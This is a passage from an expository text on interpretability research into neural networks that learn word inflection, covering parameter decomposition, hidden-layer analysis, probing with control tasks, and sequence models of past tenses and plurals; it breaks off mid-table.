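In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for splitting a network's parameters into pieces. The pieces must sum to the original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The researchers note that the first requirement is stricter than reproducing the network's behaviour, because networks with different parameters can behave identically. The successful sum of 1988 reproduced the behaviour but not the parameters.

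The AI research company Goodfire published a version for language models in May 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into *rank-one* pieces. Such a piece consists of two lists of numbers, v for the pattern it reads and u for the pattern it writes:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece adds u to the output in proportion to how strongly the activation vector matches v. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

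For each input, a separate network predicts how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while the program may keep, weaken or remove a piece with importance 0. Training adjusts the pieces and the predicted importances together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = change in output under random multipliers + change in output under the most damaging multipliers + total importance + penalty for pieces that are important often + size of Δ

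The first two terms keep the network's output the same when unimportant pieces are partly or wholly missing. The next two push towards using few pieces per input, each with a narrow role.

The changed weights in the table above show what this can achieve. They are the sum of three pieces:

| Piece | Weights into output unit 7 | Patterns that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | −3 from input 7, 3 from input 8 | the 17 regular ones |
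| Exception | 2 from input 1, 2 from input 4 | 147 |
| Idle | 5 from inputs 1 to 3, −5 from inputs 4 to 6 | none |

The exception piece alone turns the unit on for 147, and the rule piece alone gives the right answer for the 17 regular patterns, however much of the other two pieces is present in each case. The original weights contain the same rule and exception but not the idle piece, so the two networks have the same working parts even though their weights differ. A regression on the weights would instead aim to fit the idle weights as closely as the others.

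Real networks don't split as cleanly. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. The original model's prediction error was 2.71, and with all the pieces but without Δ it was 2.72. When they kept only the important pieces, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they decided which pieces were important. The model had already reached that level of error after 8% to 12% of its training, so the important pieces leave out much of what it learned later.

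### Many pieces for one set of weights

Parameter decomposition solves part of the 1988 problem, since its pieces come from the trained weights. But many sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix, in the same way that many matrices can compute the same past tenses. In a small test network, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*) split one matrix into 50 pieces that act together as a single unit. Braun and colleagues had earlier split the same type of matrix into 100 components, each roughly for a different input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the difference to a badly chosen setting in the earlier work.

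In a more extreme case, someone could invent a separate piece for each training text, designed to produce the right output for that text, and add one last piece so that they all sum to the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that although these pieces add up, they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Their method excludes this by requiring the output to stay the same whichever unimportant pieces are left in, since pieces made for other texts would interfere. The null regime of 1988 served a similar purpose by keeping ten matrices from disturbing the eleventh.

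The weakness of the exclusive regime has a modern counterpart. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a 12-layer language model, training the decomposition on only two lines of Python code. The model continues "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The resulting pieces reproduced both answers, but removing them also disrupted the model on unrelated text. The decomposition's training had not constrained what the pieces did on such text.

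When Vigouroux and Sharkey also included ordinary text, they found pieces specific to each line of code. They then swapped the outputs within two pairs of these pieces. The edited models continued "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and their predictions on other text barely changed. McMillan and Smolensky had no comparable test, because they never changed the original network's weights.

A set of pieces can still give the right answer without explaining how the network reaches it. In the web version of the Goodfire work, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) examined the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 59%, and six pieces alone give it 90%. But when a search restores the other pieces in the most damaging amounts it can find, the probability falls below 0.05%. A set of 150 pieces keeps it at 44% under the same kind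 of test. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but the full model also needs other pieces to suppress competing predictions.

The decomposition of the whole model also fails when the search for damaging combinations runs long enough. After 20 steps, the model's predictions have changed moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, the divergence is 40.2. Some of this divergence may be unavoidable, because a search can add up many tiny effects that never matter in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

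Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition from different random starting points. If the method always found the same pieces, their similarity would be 1. The average similarity between best-matching pieces was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The lists of what pieces read and write matched better, at 0.52 and 0.48. They suggest that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. If so, finding a rule among the pieces would show that one way of dividing the weights includes the rule, but other ways might not.

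Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to narrow the choice by tying each piece to a recurring pattern in the model's activations. To test how easy the pieces are to interpret, they gave another language model four texts on which one piece is active and one on which a different piece is active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For one matrix of Google's Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time with Goodfire's, which is no better than guessing. This suggests that Goodfire's method does not yet work well on larger models. But the test does not show which decomposition is right, because pieces that are easier to interpret are not necessarily the ones the network uses.

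## Reading the hidden layer of networks trained on words

In the 1986 past-tense network, a researcher could say what each weight connected. This isn't possible in a network with a hidden layer, because the hidden units have no assigned meaning, so researchers turned to studying the activations instead. In a network with 300 hidden units, each input produces 300 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 300-dimensional space. If the network treats two inputs alike, one might expect their points to lie close together.

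An early subject was NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert English text into speech sounds. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* applied two statistical methods to its hidden activations and found that the activations mainly distinguished vowels from consonants. Such methods can miss a lot, as a later network of the same type shows.

### A network that reads aloud

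In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria compared several methods on a network he had trained to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable English words. Like the past tense, reading aloud mixes regular patterns with exceptions. For example, a final "e" usually lengthens the vowel before it, as in "hive", but not in "give".

The network's input is a window of 13 positions, each with 26 units for the letters of the alphabet. A word moves through the window one letter at a time, and the network outputs the sound of the middle letter, using the neighbouring letters as context. It has 300 hidden units and two sets of 38 output units, with one unit per speech sound in each set. There are two sets because a letter such as "x" can stand for two sounds.

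Some letters are silent, so the training program must also work out which letter goes with which sound. NETtalk used matchings made by hand. Bullinaria's program compares the network's output with every possible matching and trains on the closest one. Sensible matchings recur across many words and reinforce each other, so training eventually settles on them.

After training, the network pronounced all 2,998 words correctly, including the exceptions, and 98.8% of 166 invented words. Because it pronounces "give" correctly, an analysis that groups "give" with the long-i words misrepresents how the network processes it.

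### Maps of the hidden layer

*Hierarchical clustering* builds a tree by joining the closest points into groups, then repeatedly joining the closest groups. Bullinaria first applied it to the average activations for 65 pairings of a letter and a sound. Vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly formed separate groups.

He then clustered 72 individual words containing the letter "i". The tree had one large branch for the long i and one for the short i, but "give" was in the long branch with "gibe", and "pint" was in the short branch with "tint". All the words ending in "-ind", such as "bind" and "grind", were also in the wrong branch. Someone who saw only the tree might conclude that the network had learned the rule about final "e" and none of its exceptions.

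An invented example with three hidden units, A, B and C, shows how this can happen. The output unit for the short i has a weight of 10 from C, no weight from A or B, and a threshold of 5.

| Word | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Total for short i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gibe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2, off |
| give | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +2, on |
| hit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +2, on |

"Give" is 0.4 away from "gibe" and 1.1 away from "hit", so clustering joins it to "gibe". But the two units that account for most of the distance don't affect the output unit. The real network's distances were also nearly all alike, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for the "i" words, so small differences determined which words clustering joined.

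*Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The points can then be plotted along the first two or three directions. In Bullinaria's network, the first three accounted for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variation. The first two separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they too misplaced "give" and the "-ind" words. Bullinaria had used about ten times as many hidden units as the task needed so that the network would withstand damage. Even in a version with 30 hidden units, the first three directions captured only 38% of the variation.

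*Multidimensional scaling* arranges the points on a flat page so that the order of the distances between them, from shortest to longest, matches the original as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. The exceptions moved towards the edges of their clusters but were still in the wrong clusters. The method preserves distances, but, as in the invented example, the output units do not respond to distance.

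### A direction for any grouping

*Discriminant analysis* starts from groups that the researcher supplies, in this case words with a long i and words with a short i. It searches for the direction along which the groups are furthest apart relative to their spread. Bullinaria scored each direction as follows:

score = variation between the groups / total variation

A score of 1 means that all the words in each group fall on the same point and the two groups fall on different points. To check the method, Bullinaria also assigned words to two groups at random.

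| Items | Score for true groups | Score for random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| All 511 training examples | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 14,766 words and invented words | 0.83 | not reported |

With 160 words, the method separated the random groups perfectly, just as it did the true ones. A direction in this space has 300 adjustable numbers, and 160 words impose only 160 conditions on them, so some direction almost always separates the words, however they are grouped.

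With 511 examples, the true groups scored much higher than the random ones, but the direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 real and invented words by combining beginnings, vowels and endings. The score fell to 0.83 and the groups overlapped heavily, with 6,282 items in the region where both sounds occurred.

He then adjusted the direction step by step until it classified all 14,766 items correctly. This did not solve the problem either, because the items closest to the dividing line were not the ones the network was least certain about. He had noted in an earlier account, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, that the same procedure could also separate the training examples into random groups. It failed on random groups, as it should, only in the network with 30 hidden units.

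### Control tasks for modern probes

A discriminant direction is a simple probe, and modern probes have the same weakness. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the comparison with random groups into a standard test. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the *control task*, they gave each word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

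| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising words. We can see this because each word has the same random label wherever it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, however much it had memorised. Bullinaria could use fully random groups because he scored each direction on the same words he had used to find it.

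*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the test to inflection in 25 language models. Linear probes for features such as past tense and plural were 90% to 100% accurate in English at nearly every layer, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 points. This is good evidence that the models' activations mark a word as past tense in a way that many verbs share. Probes for the base word, such as "walk" in "walked", were also accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute this accuracy mostly to surface correlations. However, the low selectivity is hard to interpret because naming the base word, much like the control task, requires a separate answer for almost every word.

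Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. For example, in Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

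Testing a probe against random labels cannot reveal whether it reads the intended property of the input or a different one. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell which of three types of reasoning a question called for. It was 100% accurate and easily beat a test with shuffled labels. But each type of question came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark. When they removed information about the source and format from the activations, accuracy fell to chance. Because reasoning type coincided exactly with source, this necessarily removed information about reasoning type too. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's success is ambiguous, but not that the model represents all three types alike.

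A probe that separates regular from irregular verbs could mislead in the same way. Many irregular verbs are very common, so the probe might be detecting how common a verb is. Testing it on regular and irregular verbs of equal frequency would reveal this, but shuffling the labels would not.

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with a copy that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It describes a version of BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe could still predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. The activations carry information about the review's words even when the network has learned nothing, so a probe is evidence of learning only if it does better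 on the trained network than on the random copy.

### Using the network's own output weights

Bullinaria found a better set of directions in the network's output weights. Each output unit has one weight for each hidden unit, so its weights define a direction in the hidden space. The unit's total for a word is the word's position along that direction. Bullinaria plotted words by their totals for the long i and the short i, and "give" and "pint" now fell on the correct sides. Exceptions such as "pint" tended to lie close to the border, as did regular words with exceptional neighbours, such as "hive". During training, similar words with different vowels pull these words both ways, so they cross to the correct side last and stay near the border.

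The true groups scored only 0.72 along the line between the two sounds, compared with 0.83 for the discriminant direction, which the network does not use. The two directions were 113° apart, where 90° would mean they were unrelated, and were still 63° apart after the step-by-step adjustment. In the network with 30 hidden units, the corresponding angles were 24° and 3°, so a readout is more trustworthy when the network has few spare units.

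The totals are the network's own answers just before the final function, so the correct placement of "give" only restates the network's answer. The plot adds the margin by which each word gets its answer. Bullinaria used the margins to predict how quickly people read words aloud, and the predictions broadly agreed with experiments. For example, people are slower on rare exceptions than on rare regular words. But the plot does not show how the network gets from letters to hidden activations, or whether some hidden units detect a final "e". The plot also depends on having one output unit per sound, which the 1986 past-tense network did not have.

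*Contribution analysis*, which Dennis Sanger introduced in 1989, breaks each total down by hidden unit. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight to the output unit, with the sign reversed if the total is negative, so a positive contribution always supports the network's answer. In the invented example, unit C contributes 7 for "give" and the threshold subtracts 5, leaving a total of 2. Removing unit C would turn the short i off, because its contribution is larger than the total.

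In a simpler model that Bullinaria and Nick Chater studied, every input depended on at least one such decisive contribution when the network had as few hidden units as possible, but no input did when it had more than 150. Removing hidden units one at a time may therefore cause errors at every step in a small network and none in a large one, even though both perform the same task.

### What damage does to exceptions

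Bullinaria wanted to know whether the network could reproduce two reading disorders that follow brain damage. People with *surface dyslexia* lose the ability to read words with irregular pronunciations correctly and tend to regularise them, for example by rhyming "pint" with "mint". People with *phonological dyslexia* lose the ability to read invented words. The existence of both disorders has supported the theory that the brain reads by two routes, one that applies rules and one that retrieves known words.

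The simplest way to damage the network was to multiply all its weights and thresholds by the same number between 0 and 1. As this number falls, every hidden activation approaches 0.5, and all the words move towards the same large negative totals. The words closest to a border cross it first, and these are mostly rare exceptions. With slight damage, the network tended to regularise these exceptions, as people with surface dyslexia do.

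Four other kinds of damage had a similar effect: shrinking each weight by a fixed amount, adding noise to the weights, removing random connections and removing random hidden units. Capping the size of the weights did not, because it moved different words by very different amounts. None of the six kinds of damage produced phonological dyslexia, and Bullinaria concluded that the two-route theory was "not dead yet".

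This complicates the test that Pinker and Prince proposed, in which damage to a network that implements rules should remove one component at a time. Here, damage removes exceptions before regular words, although the network has no separate store of exceptions. The exceptions start closer to the borders, which is enough to explain why they are lost first. Losing the regular pattern while keeping the exceptions would be stronger evidence of separate components, because the regular words start further from the borders.

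### Past-tense networks with a hidden layer

Bullinaria (1994), in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, adapted the reading network to verbs. The input was a verb's sounds followed by two markers that left room for the ending. He trained the network on 500 regular and irregular verbs and tested it on 500 others. On average, it got 89.5% of the regular verbs and 16.2% of the irregular ones right. A symbolic learning program by Charles Ling had scored 82.4% and 23.9% on different random selections from the same verbs. When Bullinaria trained the network on 1,000 regular verbs alone, it made no errors on the remaining 253.

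The moving window helps to explain this accuracy. The network uses the same weights for a sound wherever it occurs in a word, so once it has learned to copy a "b", it can do so in any position. This partly matches the instruction "copy the stem", but the network still has to learn each sound separately and cannot copy a sound that was not in its training data.

Bullinaria looked for this network's default behaviour by giving it fragments of words, rather than by analysing its hidden activations. One network, trained on 1,000 mixed verbs, received each of the 36 sounds alone and copied 35 of them. The exception was "sh", which is also the second half of "ch" and disappears when "catch" and "teach" become "caught" and "taught". Given only the two markers, the network produced d, the most common ending. Given a final sound and the markers, it chose the correct ending for every sound that had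 ended a training verb.

Bullinaria calls these defaults implicit production rules, but they depend on familiar sounds. No training verb ended in the voiceless "th" of "thin", and the network added d instead of t to verbs that did. Each sound has its own input unit, so nothing in the input marks "th" as voiceless. An English speaker who adds t to the German name "Bach" to form a past tense is extending the rule to an unfamiliar sound, which this network could not do.

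In a short 1996 paper, *Representing Regularity*, Davis, Marslen-Wilson and Hare compared the hidden activations of regular and irregular verbs. They were trying to explain why, in experiments on people, hearing "walked" makes it easier to recognise "walk" soon afterwards, but irregular past tenses do not have this effect. Some psychologists had taken this as evidence that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones.

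The network modeled comprehension by mapping the sound of a verb to its meaning and tense. It trained on the stem and past-tense forms of 988 one-syllable verbs, 11.4% of them irregular, and learned over 97% of them. For another 110 regular verbs, it received only one form in training, and it later identified over 85% of the missing forms.

For each verb, Davis and colleagues measured the difference between the hidden activations for the stem and for the past tense. The difference was smaller for regular verbs than for irregular ones, and similarity in sound between the two forms did not fully explain this. If similar activations make recognition easier, a single network can reproduce the contrast between regular and irregular verbs found in people.

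Because the same weights processed every verb, the result undermines the inference that different representations imply different mechanisms. People may still have more than one mechanism. The result also doesn't establish that the network kept regular and irregular verbs apart, because the two classes can overlap a great deal despite an average difference in distance. Even two cleanly separated clusters would not establish that the network used different hidden units for each class.

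Damage could help to answer that, but Bullinaria reports only a preliminary finding that his past-tense network made proportionally more errors on irregular verbs when damaged. As in the reading network, smaller margins could explain this without a separate mechanism. Bullinaria still argued that people need a system based on meaning as well as a network that handles both regular and irregular verbs by their sound, because "lie" becomes "lay" or "lied" depending on its meaning.

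## Sequence networks that inflect verbs and nouns

Bullinaria's networks produced each sound of a word separately, from the current contents of the moving window. An *encoder-decoder* reads the whole word first, then writes the answer one sound at a time, and each new sound depends on those already written. Researchers developed the design for machine translation and by 2016 were using it to inflect words.

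### How an encoder-decoder forms a past tense

The encoder is a *recurrent* network, which means that it carries a vector from one step to the next. To read "rip", it looks up a learned vector for the first sound, combines it with the vector it is carrying, and does the same for the other two sounds. The decoder is a second recurrent network that starts from the encoder's result. At each step it assigns a probability to every sound and to a symbol that ends the word. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these steps, each of which also depends on the stem:

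p(ript) = p(r) × p(i after r) × p(p after ri) × p(t after rip) × p(end after ript)

Many versions add attention. The decoder then also receives a weighted average of the vectors the encoder produced at each sound, so information about the final p can reach the decoder directly when it produces the ending.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, took a set of 4,039 English verbs, including 168 irregular ones, and trained a sequence network on 80% of the set. They trained another on four forms of each verb at once, with a tag in the input specifying the required form. For comparison, they ran Albright and Hayes's program, which learns explicit rules.

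| Learner | Unseen regular verbs | Irregular verbs in training | Unseen irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, past tense only | 98.9% | 97.6% | 28.6% |
| Encoder-decoder, four forms | 99.7% | 99.2% | 28.6% |
| Albright and Hayes's rules | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rule program's scores of zero may be due to how Kirov and Cotterell ran it. Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022) report in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* that the program got 38% of unseen irregular verbs right on a different split of similar data.

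The network's few successes on unseen irregular verbs included "retold" and "withdrew", whose base verbs were in the training data, and "slung", which resembles "flung" and "clung". Its only errors on irregular verbs were regular forms such as "throwed", and it produced no blends like "ated". It gave a few regular verbs the wrong vowel, as when it changed "drawl" to "drooled", an error that a rule of copying the stem and adding an ending could not produce.

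Kirov and Cotterell argue that these results answer most of the objections from 1988. The network represents "slit" and "silt" as the same sound vectors in different orders, and the Oykangand words for "straight" and "ramrod straight" as different sequences. The decoder can produce any string, so nobody has to supply candidate answers. The network trained on four forms learned faster than the one trained on the past tense alone, presumably because the same sound patterns recur across endings. Its final accuracy was not significantly higher.

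They concede that their network still cannot distinguish "write" from "right", and that it could probably learn to reverse words. The network also did not reproduce the overall dip in children's accuracy on irregular verbs, although its output for single verbs switched back and forth during training, for example between "clinged" and "clung". They deliberately set aside the question of whether the network uses rules, and say its internal computations "remain opaque". This left open Pinker and Ullman's question about symbols for stems and endings.

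### Invented verbs and random starting points

Kirov and Cotterell also tested one trained network on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs. They ranked the verbs by the probability the network assigned to a given past-tense form, and again by how many people produced that form. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, slightly higher than for the rule program.

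Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, repeated the test with 20 networks with different random starting weights, training ten on each of two versions of the data. All learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were at the high end of these ranges.

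The variation arises because the networks usually gave over 98% of the probability to a single form, so the ranking of verbs depended on tiny differences between probabilities close to 100%. For "nold", one network assigned 98.7% to "nolded" and 1.2% to "nelt". The likeliest form of each verb was usually the same across networks, but the second likeliest rarely was.

Corkery and colleagues next treated each network as one participant in an experiment and pooled the answers of 50 networks. The correlation with the human data was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. Albright and Hayes's rules fitted the human data best on six of eight measures. Stopping training early improved the networks' fit, but at that stage they got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right.

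Accuracy is a poor measure of how humanlike other network designs are, too. When Wiemerslage and colleagues removed attention from a similar network, its accuracy on unseen regular verbs fell from 97.5% to 82.7%, while its correlation with people's irregular forms rose from 0.36 to 0.44.

Corkery and colleagues also took a brief look at the network's internal vectors. They plotted the encoder's final vectors and found that verbs with the same last sounds, such as "strip", "grip" and "trip", clustered together. A network that received every word backwards still grouped the verbs by their original endings, so the clustering was not just a result of the encoder reading those sounds last. The decoder's vectors for individual sounds fell into three groups, according to whether the regular past-tense ending after them is t, d or an extra syllable. This network had to learn the voicing distinction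 from examples, whereas the 1986 network received it as part of its input.

However, the map of verbs did not explain how the network inflected them. The invented verb "stip" lay among regular verbs, yet the network turned it into "stup". In Bullinaria's reading network, the position of "give" among its neighbours likewise did not match its pronunciation.

### German plurals

In English, the regular past tense is also by far the most common, so a network that extends the most frequent pattern looks the same as one that has learned the rule. German plurals make it easier to tell the two apart, because no ending covers a majority of nouns. Some psychologists have argued that German speakers add the rare ending -s by rule and form the other plurals by analogy.

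*Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes* (Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2021) trained five encoder-decoders on 46,000 nouns. The last column of the table shows the result of an intervention described below.

| Plural ending | Example | Share of nouns | Average length of singular | Errors corrected by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Frau, Frauen | 44.7% | 11.7 letters | 43% |
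| -e | Hund, Hunde | 26.3% | 11.0 | 21% |
| none | Wagen, Wagen | 16.9% | 11.3 | 18% |
| -s | Auto, Autos | 5.4% | 8.0 | 8.7% |
| -er | Wald, Wälder | 3.5% | 10.4 | 25% |

Each network read a tag for the noun's grammatical gender, then its letters from left to right. Dankers and colleagues left out attention, so the decoder received information about the noun only through the encoder's final state. This made the networks slightly less accurate but easier to study. The networks produced the right ending for 92.3% of unseen nouns.

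Dankers and colleagues changed the input to see which cues the networks used. When they gave real nouns a false feminine tag, the vast majority of the predicted plurals switched to -(e)n. The networks also used -s surprisingly often for invented nouns, which averaged only 4.6 letters. To test whether length was responsible, the researchers put "See", "Haupt" or "Lieblings" in front of real nouns. The last part of a German compound generally determines its plural, so "Auto" (car) and "Lieblingsauto" (favourite car) both take -s. But the networks chose -s less often as the words got longer. They had learned a real statistical link between a noun's length and its plural ending, but that link doesn't hold for compounds.

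The five networks used -s more for strange-sounding invented nouns than for familiar-sounding ones, as the theory of a default -s predicts for people. But when the researchers trained 95 more networks, the difference was not statistically reliable.

They then trained probes to predict which ending the network would choose, whether or not that ending was correct. The probes used the encoder's state after the gender tag, after the first two letters, after the last two letters and after the symbol that marks the end of the word. The probes could detect -(e)n well from the gender tag alone, but for the other endings they improved as the encoder processed more of the word.

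By the end, the probes did about as well on the three common endings as a table of the most frequent ending for each combination of gender and last two letters, but they did worse than the table on -s and -er. Probes scored much lower than the table's average on a control task with meaningless labels, so they probably didn't succeed on the common endings by memorising.

A probe trained at one point in the word generally did badly at another, even when the two points were the last letter and the end symbol. The network may determine the ending only at the last step, or it may represent the same choice differently from one step to the next, unlike a symbol, which would work the same way at every step.

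To find out whether the network used the information, Dankers and colleagues stopped it after it had read a noun and changed the encoder's state h before the decoder began:

new h = h − 2 × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to h)

This moves the state in the direction that makes the probe more confident of the correct ending. Among nouns that the network had given the wrong ending, it corrected 43% of those that take -(e)n but only 8.7% of those that take -s. It seldom produced a different wrong ending, so the effect was fairly specific. Between 6% and 15% of the answers stopped being recognisable plurals, mostly because the decoder could no longer reproduce the stem, so the information about the ending is not neatly separate from the information about the stem. Most of the remaining answers did not change, so the probes had found only part of what determines the ending.

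Dankers and colleagues infer that the networks rely on gender and the last few letters, plus length as a shortcut for -s. A rule-learning program by Caleb Belth and colleagues also uses gender and final letters, in a *decision tree*, a series of questions about the noun that leads to an ending. On the same data, the program chose the right ending 89.0% of the time. The shared cues don't show that the networks also use a decision tree. The probes tested for the final choice of ending, but evidence for a tree would have to include network states that correspond to the answers to its separate questions.

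### Three hypotheses about a transformer

Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, used the errors of small transformers to infer what kind of learner they are. They adapted three hypotheses from research on subject-verb agreement:

- An *idealised symbolic learner* classifies each verb as regular or irregular and applies the appropriate rule. It never misclassifies a verb. The number of different verbs in a class affects it, but how often each verb occurs does not.
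- A *naive pattern-associating learner* connects stems with past tenses, as the 1986 network did, without necessarily representing the two classes.
- A *symbolic learner with noisy observations* has classes and rules, but sometimes misclassifies a verb or applies the wrong change. The number of verbs affects how well it classifies, and the frequency of each verb also affects which change it applies.

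Ma and Gao conclude that their transformers are noisy symbolic learners, especially for regular verbs. In their main experiments, about 90% of the errors on irregular verbs were regular forms, such as "seeked" for "sought". When they cut the number of regular verbs per training pass from 283 to 48 and kept the number of irregular verbs at 129, accuracy on unseen regular verbs fell from 77% to 59%, and accuracy on unseen irregular verbs rose from 21% to 32%. They also trained networks to write a label, "regular" or "irregular", before the past tense. With equal numbers of both classes in training, one network labelled 77% of regular verbs and 79% of irregular verbs correctly.

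The errors rule out the idealised learner but don't distinguish between the other two. The number of regular verbs also affects a pattern associator. Rumelhart and McClelland's network began to favour "gived" when they added hundreds of regular verbs. A network could produce a form like "seeked" because it misclassifies the verb and then applies a rule, or because it strongly associates stems in general with -ed. Correct labels show that a transformer can learn to classify verbs when training requires it to, but not that it does so otherwise.

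The comparison of frequency effects is also weak. Treating 32 verbs with two past tenses as regular instead of irregular changed accuracy on regular verbs by an average of 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.0 across models.

Ma and Gao came closest to testing the mechanism. They replaced the label a network had written with the correct one and let the network continue, which in one case raised accuracy on unseen irregular verbs from 10% to 54%. The label clearly influences the form that follows. But in training, "irregular" always preceded an irregular form, so a pattern associator would also learn to depend on it. A more informative experiment would look for a corresponding state inside a network that writes no labels, and change that state.

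### A Spanish pattern that networks learn differently from people

The Spanish verb *poner* (to put) has the stem *pon-* in most of its present indicative forms, such as *pones* (you put). The stem *pong-* appears in *pongo* (I put) and in all six forms of the present subjunctive, such as *ponga*. Linguists call this pattern L-shaped because the cells with *pong-* form an L in a table of the verb's forms. Neither sound nor meaning obviously explains why these seven forms share a stem, so a learner that extended the pattern to new verbs would have to learn the grouping itself.

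In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb, with different stems, and supplied a third. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2025, revised 2026) tested transformers on the same verbs. The speakers used the L-shaped stem 33% of the time, and the networks used it 43% to 49% of the time. When L-shaped verbs made up 10% or 50% of the training data, the networks used the stem more often for invented verbs that resembled real L-shaped ones. The speakers showed no reliable effect of resemblance. The networks' sensitivity to resemblance suggests that they work by analogy, though a set of narrow rules would also produce it.

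*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) compared five transformers on real and invented verbs. In three of them, the position of the grammatical tags in the input made no difference. When 10% of the training verbs were L-shaped, these three produced the right stem for 68% to 75% of the L-shaped verb forms in the test, and the other two did so for 57% and 40%.

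The study also reports that a clustering method recovered the L shape from the accuracies for each cell of the verb table. This is weak evidence, because before clustering, the researchers replaced the accuracy in each of the five cells outside the L with 1 minus that accuracy. A network that was 70% accurate everywhere would score 0.7 inside the L and 0.3 outside it, so the clustering would find a perfect L regardless of what the network had learned.

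When trained on the same data and tested on invented verbs, the three better networks used the L-shaped stem in 79% to 88% of subjunctive forms, but in at most 4% of forms like *pongo*. People used it more in forms like *pongo* (37%) than in the subjunctive (27% to 29%). The networks had apparently learned something closer to "use this stem in the subjunctive", which gives the right answer for six of the seven forms. But the invented verbs switched between consonants in ways that no Spanish verb does, which may have contributed to the failure. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the networks represent the full pattern internally without using it.

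### Removing verbs from the data

Researchers can also look for causes by changing the training data. In a *data ablation*, they remove some examples, train a new network, and compare it with one trained on all the examples. The two networks have different weights, so comparing them can show how the removed examples affect learning, but not which part of a network handles those examples. Removing part of a single trained network might show that.

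*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (Zhang, 2026) used data ablation on the Japanese past tense. The verb *taberu* (eat) becomes *tabeta*, but *shaberu* (chat) becomes *shabetta*, with a double t. Only 37 of the 3,958 verbs in the data are of the *shaberu* type. Zhang trained two kinds of transformer five times each, and these verbs accounted for 16 of 53 errors in one and 22 of 51 in the other. In most of its errors on these verbs, the network left out the doubling.

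That concentration of errors is well supported, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. The spelling of *shaberu* doesn't distinguish it from verbs of the *taberu* type, so even a learner with a perfect rule for each type would have to guess which rule applied when it first saw the verb.

Zhang also makes a causal claim, that the *shaberu* type disrupts the learning of other verbs. The evidence is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing verbs from both the training and the test data:

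| Verbs removed | Number | Transformer with a copying mechanism | Other transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
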